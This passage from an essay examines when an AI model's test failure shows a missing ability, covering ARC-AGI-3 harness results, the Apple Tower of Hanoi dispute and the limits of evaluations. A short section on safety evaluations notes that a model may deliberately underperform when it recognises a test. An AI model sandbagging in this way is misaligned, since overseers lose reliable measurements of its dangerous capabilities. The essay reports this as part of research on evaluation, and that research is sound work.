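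Chollet's line fits ARC Prize's original objection to preparing a model for the test, because a setting that helps with every long conversation does not prepare a model for any particular game. Human testers also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives the model a handicap they didn't have.

There is also a reasonable case for the minimal harness. ARC Prize argues that it gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. Choosing what to remember is part of intelligence, and a person with a poor memory can often manage with a good notebook. A failure in this harness may therefore reveal a weakness in note-taking, even if the same model plays well with its memory intact. The dispute is partly about whether the test should measure how well a model takes notes or how well it plays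 with its memory intact.

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses the provider's own compaction for long conversations.

### GPT-6 Astra and the results of December 2026

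GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which ARC Prize published a full comparison. Its best scores on the semi-private games were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
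| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort, but more effort does not always raise it, since the score was higher with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort barely affects the score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter (bottom row) beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 percentage points.

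The bottom row also raises a question about OpenAI's explanation for Sol. A model that does no extended reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score in that row by more than 60 points. The model may have gained mainly from a fuller record of the game or from compaction, or the setting may not switch off everything that the adapter carries over. ARC Prize changed these features together, as OpenAI had, so their effects cannot be separated using its table.

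The adapter was cheaper as well as better. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, against $26,098 for the best Standard run. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Astra's Standard score shows that it was far better at the games than GPT-5.6 Sol even without the adapter. Sol had scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's shared harness in July. Constantin points out that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, credits the new model with a gain that came partly from the change of harness. Her own publication, The Next Web, had printed that comparison.

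ARC Prize announced the results of its yearly competition on 4 December 2026. Its *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on the announcement, gives Standard scores for the same models and attributes the top scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon to a provider adapter. It gives only the Standard score for Fable 5.2, so the 97.7% in the table below presumably comes from an adapter too.

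| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The choice of harness changes both the order of the models and the gap between them. Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, where about 31 points separate the best model from the worst. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, where the gap is less than three points.

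These figures make it hard to separate the model's part in a failure from the harness's. The same Standard harness lowered Argon's score by nearly three times as many points as Fable 5.2's, so the ability to work well with a poor memory depends partly on the model. The share of Argon's failures that came from the harness can be estimated, but the result won't hold for models in general. Still, Argon's 49.8% does not show that it was unable to learn the games, because it learned almost all of them with a better memory.

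### Harnesses that play the game for the model

Conversely, a good score in a rich harness can overstate a model's general ability. ARC Prize worked with the Duke University team on harnesses for the games before ARC-AGI-3 launched. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and send valid moves in the known game, so neither the picture format nor the interface was the main cause of its low official score. Its score of zero on the unfamiliar game suggests that the harness had supplied an understanding of the known game that the model could not work out for itself. Chollet ruled out this kind of help in July. But two games are a small sample, and the zero shows only that this particular harness did not transfer.

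Later harnesses did better on new games. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding a route, then added one for combat and one that predicted patrols' movements. It checked its predictions against the screen. Nobody had written a solution to the maze for it. But human testers could not run code, so ARC Prize treats such results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

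The December competition gives stronger evidence that a purpose-built system can cope with unfamiliar games. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that runs without an internet connection. Because competitors build their systems for this test, the winning score is a poor guide to what the underlying model could do without help. But ARC Prize scores the systems on games it has kept from competitors, so the result reflects much more than memorised answers.

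Training can have the same effect as a hand-made harness, but the preparation is hidden inside the model. When Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, ARC Prize credited its stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles.

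The article reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, earlier models failed partly because they lacked practice at such games, which is a different cause from a lack of reasoning.

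### Apple's puzzles and their critics

A dispute over a different set of puzzles had already raised most of these questions in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without certain combinations ever being left together.

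The models did well on puzzles up to a certain size, then got almost none right. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple researchers argued that following a known procedure should be easier than finding one, so the failure was evidence of a limit in the models' ability to reason. They noticed that a model could get about a hundred moves right in the Tower of Hanoi but fail after about five in River Crossing, and suggested that large River Crossing puzzles might be rare in the training data.

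Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he drafted with Anthropic's Claude Opus, crediting the model as co-author. One of his two main objections was that the researchers had asked for every move in full, and the longest lists could not fit within the models' output limits. The shortest solution of a Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models produced a correct one for fifteen disks.

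His other objection was that the Apple researchers had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. They had used a boat with three seats for the larger puzzles, and with three seats no solution exists for six or more pairs.

The River Crossing objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers, but output limits explain less than Lawsen implied. If a move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10,000, and a model could write it out several times within the 64,000 tokens that the Apple researchers allowed. Yet accuracy was already close to zero at ten disks. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could reproduce the solution from memory. Lawsen later wrote that he had meant his reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

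Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the two disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the models still went wrong at about eight disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the models got more than a hundred pairs across. These large puzzles were easier than they sound, because with enough seats a simple repeating routine works for any number of pairs. Apple's finding that the models had trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat, a puzzle solvable in eleven crossings, still holds.

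Scoring also contributed to the Tower of Hanoi failures. An answer counted only if every move was correct. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete eight disks about 77% of the time, ten disks about 36% of the time, and fifteen disks almost never. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a steep collapse in scores without a sudden loss of reasoning at any particular size. Making occasional slips is still a limitation, and an important one for long tasks, but it is different from being unable to reason. Counting the correct moves before the first error helps to distinguish the two, and the Apple researchers reported such counts.

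### A procedure for attributing a failure

These disputes suggest looking first for faults in the task and the scoring, because such faults are easy to check for and can make the other checks pointless.

1. Confirm that the task can be done. A person or a simple program should have solved each item under the rules that apply to the model. This check would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 games pass it.

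2. Score the same runs in another way. For ARC-AGI-3, that means looking at the levels completed and the moves used as well as at RHAE, the measure that penalises extra moves. If a model finishes games slowly, its low score comes largely from the rule. ARC Prize had expected such cases to be common, but found that once leading models work out the mechanics of a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people. A score near zero from such a model is therefore more likely to reflect games it never understood than games it played wastefully.

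3. Look at exactly what the model received and returned on the failed runs. Testers should check which earlier messages were still visible at each move, whether the output hit a length limit, and whether any requests failed. ARC Prize left out one result for Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2 because the connection kept timing out, which a careless tester could have counted as a wrong answer. It also updated its ARC-AGI-3 prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models.

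4. Use the traces to form a guess and write down what would disprove it. If GPT-5.5 lost its way because it could not commit to a theory, it should still do so when it can see its earlier reasoning. If it lost its way because the harness had deleted that reasoning, it should improve. People who do not know which model or setting produced a trace should code at least a sample of them.

5. Change one feature at a time, with the same model on the same games. Two settings need four sets of runs: neither, each one alone, and both. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published all four for ARC-AGI-3. Repeating each run shows how much the score moves by chance.

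6. Check that the improved harness has not done the work itself. It should contain nothing written for the test, and the gain should carry over to games that its builders have not seen. The 97.1% that Opus 4.6 scored with a hand-made harness fails this check, while the Provider Adapter scores pass it.

7. Attribute to the model only what survives these changes, and name the conditions. A newer model that passes does not settle why the older one failed, because it may have had more practice at the genre. A second test of the same ability, in a format that developers have not seen, can help to separate practice from reasoning.

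The procedure stops at the fifth step for the failures of May 2026. Testers know that the games are solvable, that the models rarely got past the early levels, and that the harness restricted a later OpenAI model's memory. They do not know how GPT-5.5 would have played with its reasoning intact. Its score is a sound measurement of how it performed in that harness, but the claim that it "failed to compress" remains a plausible guess.

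## When a failure shows that an ability is missing

Suppose testers follow this procedure to the end and the model still fails. To conclude that it lacks an ability, they need an argument of this form:

1. Every system with ability A passes test T.
2. This system failed test T.
3. Therefore, this system lacks ability A.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Testers can check premise 2 by running the test. Premise 1 is harder to check because it covers every system with the ability, including ones nobody has built yet.

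*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. For whole systems, similarly, a pass proves that a system has the ability only if the test is sound, and a failure proves that the ability is missing only if the test is complete. A driving test that nobody can pass is sound, since no bad driver passes it, but failing it shows nothing about how well someone drives.

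Many of ARC Prize's design choices make its test sounder. Hidden games and a ban on tools make it harder for a system to pass without the ability. But the ban on tools and the minimal interface can also make the test less complete, because they can cause a system that has the ability to fail anyway.

Premise 1 is false if A is general intelligence, since people fail ARC-AGI-3 games too. It becomes more plausible as A gets narrower. If A is "able to finish these games in this harness", premise 1 is true almost by definition, but then the conclusion adds little to what the score already shows.

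*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between an ability being completely absent, partially present, and robustly present. Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% is enough to show that the model could not robustly play unfamiliar games in ARC Prize's harness, but showing that the ability was completely absent takes much more evidence.

### Competence and performance

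Cognitive scientists have long known that a system can have an ability and still fail a test of it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying knowledge, from performance, the use they make of it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply this distinction to machines.

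Psychologists have had to tell these cases apart in infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when they watched puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated in the air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone takes this as evidence that they knew about gravity and dropped their toys because of poor motor control.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who live near English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing does not require a human vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence about language than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

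Firestone recommends making comparisons between people and machines fair by giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. Some image-recognition networks had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

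In another test, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone looked for obstacles that could have hidden the ability, but networks and people had the same two answers to choose from, and pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, at least for networks of this design, though he allowed that some other test might still reveal the ability.

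Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They argue that researchers readily use it to discount a model's successes but seldom its failures. They call the assumption that a failure always shows missing competence "auxiliary oversight", because it ignores other factors that can cause a model to fail.

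One such factor is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The direct comparison often gave better results, because answering the question also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar. In another study, people beat models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

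Too little computation can also cause failure. In one experiment, a model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. The model preferred "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

The last factor they list is interference inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until further training removed them.

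It is not always clear which demands are extra. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match average people on letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool.

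Who is right depends partly on whether counting is part of analogical reasoning, just as the dispute over ARC Prize's minimal harness depends partly on whether taking notes is part of learning a game.

### What it means for a model to have an ability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability*, offer a definition that can be used to judge which failures show that an ability is missing. A model can do something if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

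One proposed test of whether a model was trying to do a task is to vary the input and see whether its answer changes as it should. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". A model told to answer 57 to everything would also get the sum right, but its answer wouldn't change with the numbers. Testers then discard the outputs where the model was not trying and check whether it succeeds reliably on the rest.

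A failure is evidence that an ability is missing only if the system tried to use that ability, so testers have to specify the ability carefully. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout. It wasn't trying to match shapes, so its failure is not evidence that it can't match them once it knows the goal. The failure is evidence that GPT-5.5 can't work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, because it did try to do that.

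Harding and Sharadin define a language model by its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt and surrounding software as conditions under which it runs. On this view, failing in one harness does not show that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds in another. They also argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, because the same conditions can hold back one model more than another. This supports Chollet's decision to accept providers' own general-purpose settings.

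Their account also allows narrower claims about a model in a particular product. A company that plans to run a model in exactly the testers' set-up may not care what the model could do elsewhere. For that company, a reliable failure in the test is good evidence that the product will fail at the same task.

### The objection that competence cannot be tested

If a model can fail any number of times and still be said to have an ability, it is hard to see what could count as evidence that the ability is missing. Someone who believes the model has it can always blame the prompt, the harness or the budget. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports that the linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault."

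*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives a reason for this view. People find sentences harder as more clauses nest inside one another because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current language models handle such sentences. If so, the models' errors reflect what they know about grammar rather than limits on time or memory.

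Researchers can test that claim by giving a model more time or memory. The claim is false for many tasks. Models do better on hard mathematics and science problems when they can write more reasoning, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort rose by 36 points when ARC Prize gave it a better memory. The claim may still hold for the grammatical patterns that the paper discusses.

Anyone who claims that a system has an ability despite failing a test of it should name the obstacle and predict that the system will succeed without it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we may still credit a model with an ability after a failure only if something else explains the failure better than the ability's absence does. Its example is models' difficulty counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the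 letters. If this explains the failure, a model that can count should do better when it receives the letters separately.

Harding and Sharadin add that testers should decide in advance how they will test whether a model is trying, and should reject conditions that give the model the answer. These rules prevent the easiest excuses but don't fully answer the objection. Testers can never try every set of conditions, so no number of failures strictly refutes the claim that a model would succeed under some of them. Failures can still make that claim improbable, as they did for Nim.

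The same standard should apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from models while excusing people's mistakes as slips. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to see human-like abilities in animals "anthropodenial". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats anthropodenial as the opposite of reading human traits too readily into a model's output.

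### How much a failure should change the odds

When premise 1 is only mostly true, a failure is evidence and not proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong the evidence is. It needs the false-failure rate, meaning the share of systems with the ability that fail the test anyway:

probability that the ability is missing = (m × w) / (m × w + (1 − m) × f)

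How strongly a failure suggests that an ability is missing depends on how often systems with the ability fail anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance before the test that the ability is missing, and that 5% of systems without it pass by luck or a shortcut. If 10% of systems with the ability fail, a failure makes it about 90% likely that the ability is missing. If 60% of them fail, a failure makes it only about 61% likely.

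The starting probability matters as well:

| Probability before the test that the ability is missing | After a failure, if f is 10% | After a failure, if f is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 28% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

Someone who already had good reason to think that a model could learn new games should still think so after the model fails a test that produces many false failures.

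False passes make much less difference. If 30% of systems without the ability passed instead of 5%, a failure with f at 10% would still mean about an 88% chance that the ability is missing. A tester who wants to learn from failures should remove obstacles for the model before closing off shortcuts.

Nobody knows how often AI models fail ARC-AGI-3 despite having the abilities it tests, but the human completion figures suggest that the rate could be high for a single game. One unfinished game is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks an ability, and perhaps also weak evidence that a model does.

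Failures in many games are stronger evidence than one failure only if they have separate causes. With f at 60% for each game, ten independent failures would raise the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to about 99%. If one fault, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning, causes all ten failures, they count as a single failure and the probability is only 61%. Researchers can fix this by changing the harness but not by adding more games.

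### What repeated failures rule out

Testers can also run the same task many times. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time, called the 95% upper limit, is roughly 3/n. A model that fails a hundred times in a row could therefore still have a success rate of about 3%.

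*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a study of how training changes models' reasoning, uses this rule to decide which problems a model cannot solve. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, the upper limit on its success rate is about 2.3%, and the study treats the chance of a correct answer as effectively zero. That is reasonable for someone who needs an answer on the first try, but not for someone who can try many times and keep the answer that works. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

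| Tries, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures. Astra's best Standard run cost $475 a game, so 300 attempts at a single game would cost more than $140,000.

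The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand failures with one prompt show little about what the model would do with another prompt, a better harness or further training, because every attempt faced the same obstacles.

### The general limits of evaluations

These problems affect safety tests too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. A system that finds a type of security flaw can do at least that much, but if it fails to find one, testers have no principled way to tell whether they brought out its best performance.

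Their main example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a different set-up from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts, so the original test had missed 95% of the flaws it could exploit. In the illustrative calculation, a false-failure rate of 95% leaves the probability at exactly 50%, which means the failure gives no information.

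Barnett and Thiergart add that a system that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may look safe but pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt. A model may also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test.

They overstate both halves of their contrast. They write that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but Harding and Sharadin point out that a model can succeed by luck or by repeating an answer from its training data. For instance, GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. A system that breaks into a computer has proved only that it can break into that one.

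Their claim that failures are not strong evidence is also too sweeping. It is true of a failure on its own, when nobody knows the false-failure rate, but testers can lower that rate by removing obstacles one at a time. If a model still fails after a serious effort to do this, the failure is much stronger evidence than GPT-4 Turbo's first result, though it is hard to know when the effort has been enough.

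Most work on improving tests does not address this difficulty. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular language model benchmarks and found 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead people who use it to make decisions. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions, such as correctness or how long the results stay valid. The ratings rest on expert judgement, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. Two of the problems they describe in detail are developers running a test as often as they like and building its answers into the system. Both would inflate scores, so fixing them makes a pass more trustworthy but does little to make a failure more trustworthy.

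Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could assess the risk of human misuse without finding everything a system can do, as long as they were better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of it. Testers might use versions of the model without safety training, or train it specifically on the dangerous task. They could probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state with its own specialists. They would also lose their advantage if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

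This kind of bound depends on the testers' resources. If a skilled team with special access fails to get a model to do something, a weaker team with less access will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart do not extend this reasoning to a system that acts on its own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had found.

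## How far and how long a diagnosis holds

A well-supported finding that a model lacks one ability may be a poor guide to its other abilities, and a worse guide to the models that replace it. Commentators who treat a failed puzzle test as a verdict on AI in general make two testable assumptions, that abilities rise and fall together and that the result will hold for later models.

### What one score predicts about another

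In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a common factor he called g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that general intelligence in this tradition describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. People who argue about AGI usually mean the number of abilities.

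Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI scores with principal component analysis, which works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This is the first component. If all its weights have the same sign, it works like an overall score.
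5. Do the same with the differences that remain, to get a second component, a third and so on.

If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the differences between models:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The largest principal component explains 10% of the variance across ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and 71% if every pair correlates at 0.68. Random data also has a largest component, so analysts compare the components they find with those from random data of the same dimensions.

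Epoch AI, a research institute, collects benchmark scores, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to them. It found one large component, which it calls general capability, and a second that barely stood out from chance. The rest looked like noise. Epoch's analyst described the second component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" and named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Agentic tasks are those a model carries out in many steps on its own.

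In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in another category almost as well as its rank on a second benchmark in the same category. Some of the individual correlations are shaky because Epoch included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about 12% of the time.

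Epoch uses this agreement to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that have taken more than one of them, so it can compare models released years apart, even when the older tests have become too easy for newer models.

The long time span is also the main weakness of the evidence for a general factor. Epoch AI acknowledges that correlations are higher when a benchmark covers many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged five to fifteen, but tall ten-year-olds do not know more words than short ones. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, whether or not the abilities depend on one another.

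Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilić from the same year, which found a single general factor. The blog attributes the disagreement to test collections that are too narrow. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence. AI may need different tests from humans, just as children need different tests from adults.

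Even when the general factor is strong, a failure on one benchmark supports only a limited conclusion. With a correlation of 0.68, a model two standard deviations below average on one benchmark should be about 1.4 below average on another, give or take 0.7. This is useful for comparing the model with other models, but it does not show how the model compares with people. If every model were excellent at programming and hopeless at grid games by human standards, the models that were better at programming might still be slightly better at the games, and the general factor would be just as strong.

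ARC-AGI-3 was also almost useless for comparing models when it launched. The four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, and differences that small are mostly due to luck.

Small networks built for puzzles show how poorly ARC scores can track other abilities. ARC Prize (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which could write software and essays, had scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. Ranking the two systems' general ability by ARC-AGI-2 score would have put the Tiny Recursive Model above Claude 3.7.

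### Uneven profiles

GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of uneven ability. OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open since the 1970s, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary that otherwise praises the model, calls the score "scandalous".

The harness accounts for some of this contrast, since Sol did far better on the public games once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. But even then it scored below OpenAI's estimate for an average human tester, though the average tester could not match its work in graph theory.

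ARC Prize links the unevenness to its two conditions for automation, which are enough knowledge and a way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions because it has a huge literature and proofs that can be checked line by line, while a game given without instructions meets neither.

The difference between people and models is probably one of degree, so ARC Prize goes too far when it adds that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. Most people fail Peter Wason's card puzzle, in which they must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Most succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same.

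A model's performance can also vary within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products. If they are roughly right, someone who judged the agents only by their attempts at writing that code would badly underrate them as research assistants.

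In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), the professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's latest model "Jagged AGI". By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard with no public instructions and wrote six games for it. Mollick still found important areas where it fell well behind people. He thinks these gaps are harder to describe than they used to be, because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

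### Scoring a profile: *A Definition of AGI*

If abilities are this uneven, a list of scores is more informative than a pass or a fail. Hendrycks and colleagues drew up such a list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities count, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by applying factor analysis to people's scores on hundreds of test batteries.

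Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, inferring rules | 0% | 7% |
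| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and using it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
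| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 gained most of its 30 points in reasoning, mathematics and the processing of sound, and none in storing new memories. A developer could act on that. The total combines these scores into a single verdict, so a system could reach 90% and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. The equal weights used to calculate the total were also chosen rather than measured.

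The rows can also mislead. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning in 2025, but a later model in the series, GPT-5.4, scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which supposedly tests the same ability. Inferring a rule from examples and discovering the aim of a game evidently require different skills, even if psychologists group them together because people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

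Hendrycks and colleagues score models without tools such as web search because, they argue, tools let developers hide a missing ability. A model that looks everything up may seem to have a reliable memory, and one that rereads a very long transcript may seem to learn from experience. They call such workarounds "capability contortions".

This rule is open to the same objection as ARC Prize's minimal harness. Companies sell models with search and code tools, and customers care whether an answer is right, not where the model found it. Educated adults also use notebooks and calculators. The rule makes sense for diagnosing the model itself, because a lookup tool cannot replace experience that nobody wrote down, but it makes less sense for predicting what a product will do.

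### Rating the demands of a task

Zhou and colleagues took a different approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Instead of starting with a list of abilities that a complete mind should have, they rated what each test question demands. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has four steps:

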